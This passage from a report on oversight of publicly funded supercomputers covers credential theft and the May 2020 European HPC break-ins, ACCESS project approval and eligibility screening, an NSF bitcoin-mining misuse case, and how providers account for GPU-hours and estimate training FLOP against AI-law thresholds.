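This seems a good design, but little public evidence supports it. Alam and colleagues report a workshop at which 45 trainees logged in and ran notebooks at the same time, which tests convenience more than security. They give no results from a simulated attack or a kill-switch drill. They also say the zones can be confusing and will be harder to manage as users and services multiply.

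### What a thief gains from each credential

Cloud customers often use API keys, secret strings that a program uses to identify itself to the provider. API keys suit software that runs unattended, because nobody has to enter a code. But they tend to end up in shared files and published code, where strangers can find them. The table compares them with the other credentials.

| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | How long it works | How to revoke it |
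|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional SSH key | Log in as the user wherever a machine accepts the key | Until somebody removes it | Delete the public key on every machine |
| Isambard-AI SSH certificate and its private key | Log in to the user's active projects | Up to 12 hours | Block the user at the jump host, or wait |
| Grid proxy certificate | Run jobs and reach files as the user | Up to a week at CMS | Cancel the long-term certificate, or ban the user at each site |
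| Grid access token | Only what the token lists | Three hours at Fermilab; CMS is aiming for one | Stop issuing new tokens and wait |
| Cloud API key | Whatever the key permits, which may include renting more GPUs | Usually until somebody deletes it | Delete the key at the provider |

A thief cannot use an SSH certificate without its private key, but an access token works for anyone who holds it. A cloud API key is dangerous because it lasts so long, but the customer can easily cancel it. The provider checks each request against its own records, so deleting the key should take effect almost immediately. The customer has to notice the theft first, and if the cloud account has no spending limit, the bill grows until then.

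Suppose a thief copies two credentials at 10:00 on Monday, an hour after they were issued. A three-hour access token like Fermilab's would work for another two hours, and a week-long proxy like those at CMS would work for another 167. If staff discover the theft at 10:00 on Tuesday, the token will have expired 22 hours earlier, but the proxy will still have almost six days left, so staff must get every site to reject it. A thief who also copied the vault token could keep requesting new access tokens for up to a week.

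### Jobs that outlast the login

Once a stolen certificate expires, the thief can't use it to log in again, but jobs the thief has already submitted may keep running. On Isambard-AI the certificate controls access to the login node. Slurm then runs accepted jobs under the project's user name, apparently without needing the certificate again.

If the thief in the example had stolen the student's 12-hour certificate, it would have worked until 21:00 on Monday. Before then, the thief could have filled the queue with jobs to run on Tuesday. On 400 GPUs, those jobs would take 25 hours to use up an entry-level award of 10,000 GPU-hours. Even if they started at once, they would run for more than half of that time after the certificate expired. Staff therefore have to cancel the jobs as well as block the user.

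Grid jobs depend more on their credentials. A job whose token has expired can keep computing, but it can't fetch or save files at sites that require a valid token, so Fermilab's software keeps supplying new ones. Cutting off that supply would disrupt much ordinary research, but it would affect a cryptocurrency-mining job less, because mining doesn't need the grid's storage.

When staff suspect that a cluster's machines are insecure, they have to decide what to do with users' jobs. Two centres made different choices in May 2026. The University of Innsbruck disabled logins for about four hours on 8 May while it investigated a newly reported software flaw, and no jobs were lost, according to its notice, *LEO & LCC3* (2026). The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ), near Munich, closed its AI systems for 98 hours from 15 May because of flaws in the operating system. LRZ's *Unscheduled Maintenance,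 19 May 2026* (2026) explains that queued jobs kept their place, but all running jobs were ended and users had to resubmit them. LRZ found no sign that anyone had used the publicly known methods of attack against its machines, so its users lost work because of a precaution. But a centre that keeps running jobs during a real break-in may also be running the intruder's.

### The break-ins of May 2020

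In May 2020 several European supercomputer centres discovered that intruders had been using their researchers' accounts. The first machines went offline on 11 May, including ARCHER in Edinburgh, which was then the UK's national supercomputer. Victims in Germany included LRZ and centres in Jülich, Stuttgart, Dresden and Karlsruhe.

The intruders moved between centres using stolen SSH keys. Researchers who need a lot of computing often have accounts on several machines, and many kept private keys on one machine for logging in to another. James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, points out in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026) that SSH also keeps a list of the machines a user has visited. An intruder who took over an account could therefore often find both the next target and the key to it. TU Dresden's *Security Restrictions* reports that the incident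 spread through direct SSH connections between computing centres.

LRZ's statement of 21 May, quoted in Duo's *stolen credentials behind supercomputing attacks*, gives the clearest explanation of how the intruders got in. LRZ blamed a combination of two weaknesses. Some users kept private keys with empty passphrases on outside systems, so anyone who copied a key file could use it immediately. A software error then let an intruder with an ordinary account gain administrator rights. Davenport said in June 2026 that the wider university community still did not know what that error was.

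The intruders' motive is less clear. The security team at EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported that a group was using academic machines to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. In at least one case the mining ran only at night to avoid attention. EGI listed victims in China, Europe and North America, according to Duo's *supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks*. But SecurityWeek reported that EGI had described two incidents and warned that they might not be connected. In the other, according to Duo, the intruders installed a hidden way back in and software that erased their traces, but no mining program.

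The centres' accounts give little support to the idea that mining explains all the break-ins. LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, called it an unproven hypothesis in *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) and said his staff would have noticed a sudden rise in power use. He was just as doubtful about a rumour that the intruders wanted coronavirus research. Davenport suspected the mining was camouflage. EGI (2020) said on 20 May that it had no evidence of any effect on its federation's data centres, so its analysis seems to have drawn on machines elsewhere. Mining probably happened at some sites, but nobody has publicly established why the intruders broke into the others.

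Most of the centres with published dates were closed for between ten days and a month:

| System | Went offline | Came back |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | 21 May |
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May |
| ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0, Karlsruhe | Mid-May | Mid-June, without SSH keys |
| SuperMUC-NG, LRZ | Mid-May | Still offline on 1 June; daytime access planned within days |

"Offline" often meant only that users couldn't log in. ARCHER's team said that running and queued jobs would continue, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020), and LRZ's machines were still computing on 1 June. Staff found no evidence of a break-in on the earlier Isambard, a smaller machine, and it kept running queued jobs for a while. They then deleted the remaining jobs to install security updates, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020).

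Revoking the stolen keys caused a lot of work because the centres couldn't tell which ones the intruders had. ARCHER made every user set a new password and upload a new key, and users' self-service requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*, 2020). Stuttgart locked out anyone who had not changed both their password and key by 3 June, according to HLRS's *Password change* (2020). The Flemish centres had found nothing unusual on their machines, but VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) announced that they would cancel every key uploaded before 20 May. This was probably wise, since some of the intruders had been erasing their traces.

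Single sign-on added to the problem at Bath, because a student's supercomputer password also opened her email and the system for her upcoming online exams. Davenport's team feared that the intruders had been collecting passwords since 3 May, ten days before the team closed the supercomputer, Balena. It reset the passwords of people who had used Balena in that period, but decided against resetting them for all 25,000 university users with exams starting on 18 May. The university's filters also classified emails warning of the incident as spam.

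### Controls since 2020

The simplest response was to ban empty passphrases, and LRZ and Dresden both did so, but a centre can't check whether users comply. Davenport explains that an administrator has the user's public key but can't find out whether she protects the private one, or even which computer she keeps it on.

A second factor depends less on users being careful. When ARCHER reopened, users needed both a key and a password, so a copied key was no longer enough. An intruder who also collected passwords could still have got in, but a code that changes every minute or so is harder to reuse than a password. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology introduced such codes that summer (KIT, 2020) and asked users for one at most once an hour.

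At a meeting on 26 May 2020, British research software engineers wondered whether two-factor login was excessive. The HPC-UK notes call it a reasonable way to stop attackers moving from one system to another, and say American centres already used it widely. The engineers worried mainly about automated work, since a program that submits jobs overnight can't read a code from somebody's phone. Karlsruhe dealt with this by allowing keys that needed no second factor but could each run only one staff-approved command, which limited what anyone could do with a stolen key.

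Dresden also stopped users from connecting directly by SSH to machines outside the university, and required outsiders to connect through its private network. This made a stolen key less useful for reaching another centre, but it hindered researchers who had good reasons to work on several machines.

The British engineers listed SSH certificates as an option in 2020, and Isambard-AI shows how certificates deal with the stolen keys. If a student leaves a private key on another machine, a thief who finds it months later can't use it, because its certificate expired the same day and getting a new one requires her university login. She can keep her current private key on her laptop, where an intruder who has taken over a login node can't simply copy it. If the laptop itself is compromised, the intruder can use any certificate there and may be able to take over her next login too.

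None of these login controls fixes the other weakness LRZ found, the error that gave ordinary users administrator rights. Security updates help once a fix exists, but Davenport believes nobody had one in May 2020. Bath also found updates hard to schedule, because staff had to wait for jobs that could run for a week. Isambard-AI can update its jump hosts without interrupting the service, and its separate zones should limit what an intruder with administrator rights on a login node can reach.

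Similar abuse has continued. CERN's *Computer Security* (2025) describes a site on the collider's grid where attackers took over dozens of servers and mined cryptocurrency for months before anyone noticed in October 2024. With that much control, they had little need for any one researcher's token. CERN thinks the attackers may have earned a five-figure sum in dollars, and estimates that the site lost 30 to 40 months of staff time and about a tenth of its investment in computing.

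## Project approval and access policies across several institutions

A user with a valid certificate can access only her own projects' accounts. What she may compute depends on earlier decisions to approve a project and add her to it. On publicly funded machines, four parties usually share these decisions. Her home institution vouches for her. A funder or review panel approves the project and grants it an allocation, a fixed amount of computing time. The project's leader, the principal investigator (PI), chooses the other members. The site that runs the machine creates their accounts, holds them to the allocation and applies an acceptable-use policy that sets out what they may not do.

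The division is clearest in ACCESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), because a different organisation handles each part. ACCESS gives researchers free computing time on supercomputers around the United States, but each university or research centre runs its own machine.

### One request and what each party knows

Suppose that in autumn 2025 a materials scientist at a university in Ohio wanted to train a model to predict which compounds would make good batteries. She already had an NSF grant for the research. Under ACCESS's allocation policies, her request went like this:

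1. She logged in through her university and gave her email address there. ACCESS refuses Gmail and Yahoo addresses, and the address has to match the institution she names.
2. She applied for an Explore project, the smallest of four sizes, which requires only an abstract. According to the University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program*, the form takes 10 to 20 minutes and many users hear back within a day. She received 200,000 credits, and could have another 200,000 after a short update.
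3. She exchanged credits for time on a particular machine, such as the ACES cluster at Texas A&M University. Staff there could approve, change or refuse the exchange, depending on their spare capacity and whether the work suited the machine.
4. She added a doctoral student and a colleague at a university in Brazil.
5. Texas A&M gave all three accounts, and they could run jobs until the project's time ran out.

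| Party | What it decides | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her university | Whether to vouch for her | Her identity and her job | The full request, and what she runs |
| ACCESS and NSF | Whether the project gets time | The stated purpose, the grant and the members' names | What each job computes |
| The PI | Who joins | The research and her colleagues | A colleague's other employers, or a job she hasn't looked at |
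| Texas A&M | Whether to accept the project on its machine | The request, and each user's jobs and hours | Whether a job serves the stated purpose |

The university sees less of the scientist's project than the other institutions do, even though it knows her best. ACCESS publishes only the principal investigator's name, the title and the abstract, and keeps the rest of the request confidential to the applicants, the reviewers, its own staff, the sites and NSF.

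ACCESS reviews larger requests more closely. The next size up, Discover, requires a one-page description, and Accelerate requires three to five pages, which members of a review committee read. Maximize projects have no upper limit, and a full panel meets twice a year to judge them. At every size, reviewers consider the methods, the research plan, how efficiently the project will use the machine, and how well it fits any supporting grant. If the grant has already passed peer review, ACCESS doesn't review the scientific merit again. This spares researchers a second review of the same idea, but the grant's reviewers may not have seen a detailed plan for the computing.

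Project setup is more centralised on Isambard-AI. Alam and colleagues describe an "allocator" who creates the project, sets its limits and gives the principal investigator their role.

### Rules on purpose, ethics and nationality

ACCESS accepts work in any field and with any source of funding, as long as the researchers are prepared to publish it. Companies can lead projects, but ACCESS does not support proprietary or confidential work. It would presumably refuse a project like the sensitive-sector model that a company trained on Isambard-AI if the company wanted to keep the results secret.

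US military service academies qualify for ACCESS on the same terms as universities. The publication requirement probably keeps out secret weapons research, but it wouldn't exclude openly published work with military uses, such as better navigation for drones.

None of the four review criteria covers ethics or the harm that a finished model might do. A university ethics board may have examined the research, but these boards mostly protect research participants. A project that trains a model on published protein data has no participants, so it might get GPU time without anyone considering misuse. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues note that the UK made AI safety research a priority for its national AI machines. That affects which projects get time, but it doesn't screen the other projects for danger.

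The rules on people have changed faster than those on purpose. In July 2025 NSF issued a notice on research security. ACCESS responded that September by requiring every user's email address to match a recognised institution, according to ACCESS's *Important update* (2025). On 1 October, ACCESS (2025) announced that users must have no association with anyone on five US government lists:

- countries designated as state sponsors of terrorism
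- the Entity List of organisations that face export restrictions
- companies covered by Executive Order 14032, which limits American investment in parts of China's defence and surveillance industries
- the Defense Department's 1260H list of Chinese military companies
- the Defense Department's 1286 list, which includes foreign research institutions it considers a security risk

Apart from the first, these lists mainly name organisations, so a user's employer usually matters more than their citizenship. A Chinese citizen who works at a university in Ohio can use ACCESS, but a Canadian who works at a listed Chinese university can't. ACCESS's wording is confusing, though. In one answer to researchers it welcomes users from known organisations abroad, but in another it counts anyone "from a country other than the U.S." as unaffiliated, and unaffiliated people can't join a project.

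Individual sites can be stricter than ACCESS. If export controls restrict access by country, as they sometimes do at EuroHPC, the provider may need to know a user's nationality as well as their employer.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is another American route to free computing. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) sends some applicants to NAIRR, manages some allocations itself and leaves others to ACCESS, so its users may have gone through different approval processes. TACC also applies its own account rules. It announced that from 6 January 2026 every user would need an approved institution and a matching email address, and it listed the Chinese service qq.com among the addresses it would refuse.

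### Approval covers a project, not its jobs

In the best-documented case of an approved user breaking the terms of public supercomputers, a researcher mined bitcoin on NSF-funded machines at two universities. NSF's inspector general (NSF OIG) reported in March 2014 that he had used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce coins then worth between $8,000 and $10,000, which made sense only because somebody else was paying for the computing.

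He was an authorised user, and the computing time he took belonged to NSF-funded projects, so a check on his identity or on whether those projects were active would have found nothing wrong. According to NSF OIG's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), staff at one of the centres noticed one weekend that his account had an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and considered whether somebody had stolen the account. When they contacted him, he said he had started the processes as part of his research. The centre later established that the processes were mining bitcoin.

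An unusual network connection exposed him, and the project's approval gave him a cover story. If he had avoided that connection, he might have continued for longer. Both universities also told the inspector general that he may have tried to hide his activity, for instance by reaching one supercomputer through a mirror site in Europe.

His authorisation also made him harder to prosecute. The inspector general's investigators did not find enough evidence of unauthorised access for a criminal case, although neither centre allowed mining. NSF suspended him across the government and proposed to debar him, but eventually settled for voluntary exclusion and community service. An auction of the mined bitcoin later returned almost $820,000 to NSF, according to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress*. This was more than five times what the computing had cost, entirely because bitcoin's price had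 risen.

### When the purpose changes

The bitcoin miner must have known that mining was outside his project. A more ordinary problem is research that drifts from its approved purpose. Suppose the battery scientist's model works badly, and her student uses the remaining time to train a general chemistry chatbot, which may be good science but which nobody approved.

ACCESS has a chance to notice a change of plan halfway through. For the three smaller project sizes, it releases half the credits at the start and the other half only after a progress report of up to three pages. It also asks for a final report, in which the PI briefly describes any significant departure from the plan. ACCESS learns only what the PI chooses to include in these reports. If the student starts the chatbot after the progress report, ACCESS may not hear about it until the computing is over. That could be years after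 the original approval, because projects can last as long as the grant behind them.

Programmes can monitor how much computing a project uses much more closely. The US Department of Energy grants time on its supercomputers through a scheme called ALCC. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that had used less than 10% of its time by 1 November 2026 was to lose a quarter of what remained. A project that had used 50,000 of its million hours, for example, would lose 237,500. The rule frees time for other researchers, but it also gives groups with unused hours a reason to run jobs, whether or not the reviewers approved that work.

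### Members who join after review

On ACCESS, a principal investigator (PI) can add members to a project after the reviewers have finished. The PI is responsible for checking that each new member is eligible, including against five government lists, but can let a co-PI or an "allocation manager" add members too. On projects that TACC manages itself, PIs can also appoint delegates to add members. The person choosing a project's other users may therefore be someone no reviewer considered.

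A PI has no special access to a collaborator's employment records, though she may well know his research better than any official does. He could hold a second post at a listed university that his email address doesn't reveal. ACCESS also forbids a PI to act as a proxy for a foreign researcher and requires her to play a substantive part in the project. Reviewers can judge from a long proposal whether she meets these requirements, but a short abstract gives them little evidence.

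In 2026 ACCESS stopped letting PIs add new international users themselves and gave the task to its own staff, according to the minutes of its executive council, *2026-03-03* (2026). NSF also wanted to know in advance why each project needed the person. The staff can check the lists more consistently than hundreds of PIs can, but they know less about the collaborator and still depend largely on what the PI tells them.

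### Barred institutions on the ACCESS login page

The change followed a complaint from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), who wrote to NSF in January 2026 that Chinese institutions on restricted lists had obtained approved access and login credentials through ACCESS. They included the People's Liberation Army's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities closely tied to China's defence industry. He pointed out that Texas A&M's ACES cluster contains NVIDIA H100s, which need a licence to be exported to China.

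Moolenaar's evidence was mainly the menu of institutions on the ACCESS login page. Nextgov/FCW reporters searched the menu for "China" and found dozens of academic institutions (*Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing*, 2026). This is weaker evidence than Moolenaar suggested, because the menu lists institutions whose logins the federation can accept, and a student at one of them still needs a project to run anything. Moolenaar cited no accounts, projects or jobs. He asked NSF for records of the projects and machines involved, with a deadline of 6 February.

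In May the House Select Committee on China announced that NSF had found "a number of ineligible users" and closed their accounts (*Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing*, 2026). The committee didn't say how many there were, who employed them or what they had computed. By then a retired American astronomer with a Gmail address was also ineligible, so the ineligible users may include people with no link to China. The announcement confirms that ACCESS had failed to apply its own rules to everyone, but it doesn't establish that a Chinese military university used an American supercomputer.

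The House Select Committee on China has published much larger numbers about the Department of Energy. Its report *Containment Breach*, written with the House intelligence committee, counted about 4,350 papers between June 2023 and June 2025 that received the department's funding or support and involved Chinese research relationships. About 2,200 of them involved partners in China's defence research and industrial base. These figures measure joint research rather than remote access, since a co-author can contribute a chemical sample or an equation without logging in to the other side's computer.

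Neither the inspector general nor the committee reported a case of anyone training a dangerous AI model on a publicly funded supercomputer. Moolenaar mentioned model training only as something barred institutions might be able to do. This is modest reassurance, because an approval process that doesn't include checks on individual jobs would be unlikely to detect such a case.

### Every party relying on another's check

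ACCESS had barred users from listed institutions more than three months before Moolenaar wrote, but it relied on PIs to apply the rule. On 19 February 2026 NSF gave ACCESS two weeks to produce a plan for checking international users properly, according to ACCESS's *2026-02-24* (2026). NSF wanted each PI to declare any international users, justify including them and attest that they were eligible. ACCESS would then verify this information before approving the project. PIs would have to recertify their international members every year, and ACCESS would send NSF a list of them every six months.

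The council's discussion shows how easily a check could be missed if each organisation assumes another is responsible for it. One member worried that the sites might see the matter as ACCESS's problem. Others stressed that the sites had to vet users themselves and not assume ACCESS had cleared them. Another member wanted NSF to certify the list of permitted institutions so that everyone would use the same one. According to the minutes of 3 March, ACCESS asked NSF for clarification, and NSF left the details to ACCESS but allowed no flexibility in the requirements.

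A second check helps only if it uses different information from the first. If ACCESS and Texas A&M both rely on the employer a user enters and her university email address, both will miss an undeclared second job. They will also both admit a former employee whose university forgot to close her account, because her email address will still match the employer she enters.

Screening institutions by name can fail. In February, ACCESS staff were checking institutions against a screening list by hand, and one council member doubted how accurately they could match names across different lists. For example, Moolenaar wrote "National University of Defense Technology" in his letter, while the Nextgov/FCW reporters wrote "National University of Defense and Technology" in their article. An exact-match search would treat these as two institutions.

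Science gateways make it harder still to know who is using the machine. A gateway is a website that lets scientists run ready-made software on a supercomputer without learning how to use one. The supercomputing centre may see all the gateway's jobs under one shared account. ACCESS's cybersecurity staff warned that if gateways couldn't link each job to a person, ACCESS might have to close them or make every visitor register, which would defeat much of their purpose. The council left gateways out of its plan for the time being because their users don't have direct access to the machines. This is a reasonable priority, since someone who can only run a fixed chemistry program can't use it to train a chatbot, although a barred user could still run the chemistry program. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) is stricter about accounts at its own supercomputing centre, where it bans group accounts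 and the sharing of individual ones.

### Does a ban at one site reach the others?

If two sites keep separate lists of users, a person banned by one can carry on at the other. In the bitcoin case, the first centre prevented this by alerting the other NSF supercomputing centres. One of them searched its records and found that the same user had been mining there too, connecting remotely from his home and office in another state. Both centres stopped his jobs and froze his accounts. They then told his home institution, which discovered that he had been mining Litecoin, another cryptocurrency, on its machines.

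Neither the second centre nor the home institution appears to have noticed the mining before the alert. NSF could also end the user's access to every supercomputer it funded, which no single university could have done. The alert worked because the centres shared a funder and had a reason to cooperate. The inspector general's two accounts don't indicate that anyone told centres run by other agencies or countries. If he had moved to a European machine with a new project, its operators might have had no reason to refuse him.

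Sites with the same funder don't necessarily share records. In February 2026, NSF demanded, among other things, a plan to make ACCESS's user records match the accounts that existed at the sites. ACCESS and the sites first had to agree on what counted as an active account, and the council was still collecting each site's definition that week. Until they agreed, ACCESS could remove someone from a project without knowing whether that person's account at a particular centre was still open.

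### The cost of closing the gaps

Requiring re-approval when a project changes would deal with drift, if PIs reported the changes. ACCESS usually decides small requests within two weeks, so asking the battery scientist to explain her chatbot would not be very burdensome. The largest projects, however, could wait months for the next panel. Researchers also change direction constantly, often because their first idea failed, so reviewing every change would be continual work. A more sensible rule would require approval only for large changes, such as when a simulation project starts training a general-purpose model or asks for far more computing. Staff could decide these cases quickly, consulting an expert when necessary, which would avoid the wait for a panel.

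Requiring users to declare the purpose of each job would further help a site detect use that differs from the approved project. A user might choose "train a model", "run a finished model" or "simulate a material" when submitting a script, and the site could compare the answer with the way the job behaves. Dishonest users would lie, as the bitcoin miner probably would have, since he told staff that his jobs were research. But his answer would have been on record before anyone questioned him, which might have helped investigators show that he had deceived the centre.

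The burden of declarations depends mostly on how detailed they are. Choosing from a short menu takes seconds, and a program that submits a thousand similar jobs could fill in the choice automatically. Writing a justification for every job would be too much work for a student who runs dozens of small tests in an afternoon. She would soon start pasting the same sentence into every job, and staff would learn nothing from it.

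A shared suspension list has the best evidence behind it, because the alert between NSF centres led to the discovery of mining that two other institutions had missed. But it could also spread mistakes. A shared ban based on a duplicated identifier, like the one on LUMI, could lock out the wrong person everywhere. In the bitcoin case, both centres also froze the accounts of the user's whole research group. That may have been prudent for a few days while staff investigated, but a permanent list should include only people with a finding against them, and give them a way to appeal. An urgent alert can follow a looser standard, as long as each site checks its own records before banning anyone.

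Stricter checks on international users already affect people who have done nothing wrong. In March 2026, ACCESS was emailing users who had personal email addresses and giving them a week to respond, with one more reminder before it closed their accounts, according to its minutes, *2026-03-17* (2026). Smaller institutions also had trouble joining the NAIRR pilot because of problems with institutional identity, according to the same minutes. If one project member has a mismatched address, ACCESS refuses all new requests from the project, including requests for more time.

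ACCESS's *2026-07-21* (2026) records that the new framework for international users was due at the end of July. By then NSF had announced a wider policy for the financial year beginning in October. Northwestern University explains that the policy bans using NSF funds for collaborations with certain restricted organisations. Senior researchers on NSF projects also can't hold posts at those organisations or take research support from them. According to ACCESS's *2026-07-14* (2026), NSF told the council that the policy would affect ACCESS.

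The University of Kentucky warned its researchers that NSF seemed to be interpreting "collaboration" broadly, perhaps including co-authorship, but had not defined the term. The university offered to screen foreign partners for them. A large university can afford a team for this, but a small college may advise its staff to avoid foreign partners, which would probably stop some useful and lawful research.

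A barred researcher without an account could email his code to a friend with an approved project, who would run it under her own name and send back the results. Her identity and employer would pass every check, and if the work resembled her own, a job declaration might not reveal his involvement. ACCESS's rule against acting as a proxy covers this arrangement, but enforcing it would require finding out whose research the job served.

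## Measuring each job's use of compute

A provider can measure how much hardware a job used and for how long, even when it can't tell whose research the job serves. Providers rarely count FLOP directly, so they estimate it from the hardware and the time.

### What the scheduler records

Slurm, the scheduler on Isambard-AI, can keep an accounting record of every job and of each step within it, according to Slurm's *Accounting and Resource Limits*. Suppose a company runs a one-day training job on 512 H100 GPUs in a cluster that uses Slurm. The record would include:

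- the user name and the project that pays
- the hardware reserved, here 64 nodes with eight GPUs each
- the start and end times, 24 hours apart
- the charge to the project

Multiplying 512 GPUs by 24 hours gives 12,288 GPU-hours. This figure reliably measures what the company reserved, because Slurm itself assigned the GPUs. But Slurm counts GPUs only if administrators configure it to. By default it tracks processors, memory, nodes, energy and a few other things, according to *Trackable RESources (TRES)* by SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm.

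The charge is a worse guide to GPU use, because each site chooses its own weights. In SchedMD's example, a processor costs 1 unit, a gigabyte of memory 0.25 and a GPU 2. A job with one processor, 8 gigabytes of memory and four GPUs would cost 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 units. If the site charges only for the most expensive of the three, the job costs 8 units. If the site sets no weights, Slurm charges only for processors, and the job costs 1 unit.

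Centres also use different units. Until recently, RWTH Aachen University in Germany billed one GPU-hour as 24 core-hours (*Introduction to computing time*), where a core-hour is one processor core used for one hour. In June 2026 it began showing machine-learning quotas in GPU-hours and converted the old balances at the same rate (*ML compute quota now shown in GPU-h*, 2026). GWDG, another German centre, uses a different rate for each type of node (*Accounting Core-h*). Forschungszentrum Jülich lists computing time in core-hours and in EFLOP, units of 10^18 operations, which is closer to what AI laws use (*Apply for computing time*). Comparison between these centres is best done from the hardware used and how long each job ran.

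Running totals can also mislead, because Slurm can make old use count for less so that a group that computed heavily last month doesn't stay at the back of the queue. With a half-life of two weeks, 10,000 GPU-hours would count as 5,000 after two weeks and 2,500 after four. This helps users share a machine, but it makes the totals useless for measuring a training run. Better HPC tells administrators to switch it off if they use its accounting software. The individual job records still give the full amount.

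### Combining records from many sites

A physics experiment may run jobs at more than a hundred grid sites with different schedulers. To add up its use, the sites need to describe their jobs in the same terms. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) and EGI do this with APEL, a system designed in 2006 whose name stands for Accounting Processor for Event Logs. It works roughly like this:

1. At each site, APEL software reads the logs of Slurm or another scheduler, along with the grid's own log of submitted jobs, and stores the results in a local database.
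2. It puts each job into a standard record, or adds up the month's jobs into a summary.
3. The site sends the records to a central repository. Sites that use the ARC gateway software sign each message, according to NorduGrid's *ARC Accounting Technical Details*.
4. A web portal shows the totals.

EGI's *Grid Accounting* sets out the standard record for each job. Every site must report its own name and the job's number, start and end times, running time and processor time. It must also report a benchmark score for its processors, so that an hour on a fast machine can count for more than an hour on a slow one. The user's name and the number of processors are optional. If a site leaves out the user's name, the repository enters "None".

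APEL works for dividing up physicists' computing, but it would be a poor way to find large training runs. The standard job record has no field for GPUs, so a job that uses one processor and four GPUs is recorded as a one-processor job. APEL also counts only completed jobs and assigns each to the month in which it ended. A 30-day job that began on 20 January would not appear until it ended on 19 February, and all 720 hours would be counted in February.

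Monthly summaries lose more detail, because they give the number of jobs and their total hours but not how long each job ran. Corbett (2026) reported in *Accounting plans for the ENSURE project* that 135 of the 141 WLCG sites were sending summaries by June 2026. The grid's operators have discussed whether they still need individual job records or figures for each user, according to WLCG's *Integration of the new benchmark in the accounting workflow*. Dropping them would simplify the system, but the central records could no longer show one person's use across several sites.

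The move from certificates to tokens has also made it harder to identify which research group a job belongs to. A certificate-based job carried its group's name in a consistent way. With tokens, accounting software can infer the group from the token's issuer, but only if each group has its own issuer. Dack (2025), in *Accounting of Jobs Submitted with Tokens*, points out that some issuers, such as EGI's Check-in service, serve several communities, so the grid's developers had to find another way to link a job to its group.

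GPU accounting is still being introduced. EGI's cloud group had drafted a GPU record by February 2021, but *IRIS Accounting and APEL* (Coveney, 2026) still listed GPU accounting as "to be deployed" in January for IRIS, which pools computing for British physics and astronomy. In *Next-Generation Accounting Architecture for WLCG and EGI*, Coveney, Dewhurst and colleagues (2026) call the current technology outdated and propose a complete redesign. The new system will accept GPU totals and compare sites' figures with the experiments' own records. Corbett expects all sites to be sending data to it by the end of 2028 and expects it to become the official record in early 2029.

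### What a cloud bill measures

Cloud customers pay for the time they hold a machine. Heim and colleagues found that providers bill for on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours, and for reserved machines in units from days to months. No major provider publishes its exact procedure. If the company in the example reserves 512 GPUs for 30 days, its invoice will probably show 368,640 GPU-hours even if the company spends the first week fixing its software.

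Research clouds publish their accounting formats, so these are easier to examine. EGI's *Cloud Accounting* describes a record based on the Open Grid Forum's Usage Record standard. The record covers a virtual machine, which a site can report while it is still running by leaving the end time blank. A long rental therefore appears in the accounts sooner than a long grid job.

But the cloud record may show little about how hard the machine worked. In EGI's sample, a machine with two processors has run for 181 days, and its processor time is exactly twice its running time, as if both had been busy throughout. The draft GPU record has separate fields for the time a GPU was attached and the time it was active. EGI's cloud group expected the two times to be identical at first, because a site couldn't see a GPU's utilisation from outside the customer's virtual machine. The draft allows fractions of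 a GPU, so two machines that share one can each report half.

Cloud providers also meter the data entering and leaving their systems. Heim and colleagues suggest that these measurements could show whether machines elsewhere took part in the same training run, which a count of GPU-hours can't show.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

A provider can convert hardware and time into operations with one multiplication:

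FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the job achieves. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second for dense 16-bit arithmetic, which is commonly used for training. "Dense" means the figure excludes a mode in which the chip skips some zeros, doubling its rated speed.

Suppose the company repeats its one-day job for 30 days, and the provider assumes 40% utilisation:

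- 30 days is 2,592,000 seconds, so 512 chips give about 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds.
- At the peak rate, that would be 1.31 × 10^24 FLOP.
- At 40% of the peak, it is about 5.25 × 10^23 FLOP.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 19 times as much. The company would need 19 such months to reach it, or one month with about 9,700 H100s.

The 40% is an assumption, and changing it changes the answer in proportion:

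| Assumed utilisation | FLOP in 30 days | 30-day months to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.63 × 10^23 | 38 |
| 40% | 5.25 × 10^23 | 19 |
| 60% | 7.88 × 10^23 | 13 |
| 100% (the 16-bit ceiling) | 1.31 × 10^24 | 7.6 |

The peak rate needs as much care as the utilisation. The ceiling calculated earlier for Isambard-AI used 3.9 × 10^15 operations per second for each GPU, about four times the 989 trillion used here. A factor of two comes from using 8-bit arithmetic, and the other factor of two seems to come from the mode that skips zeros. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, that many GPUs would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, so Heim and colleagues presumably assumed a lower peak or allowed a generous margin.

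The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for AI developers include this hardware-based method and a second one based on the model's architecture. For a common type of language model, a rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per internal number for each word fragment the model trains on. A model with 70 billion internal numbers trained on 1.25 trillion word fragments would need 6 × 70 billion × 1.25 trillion, or 5.25 × 10^23 FLOP. The provider could use this result to check the first estimate, but it would have to get the model's size and the amount of training data from its customer.

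### Where the estimate goes wrong

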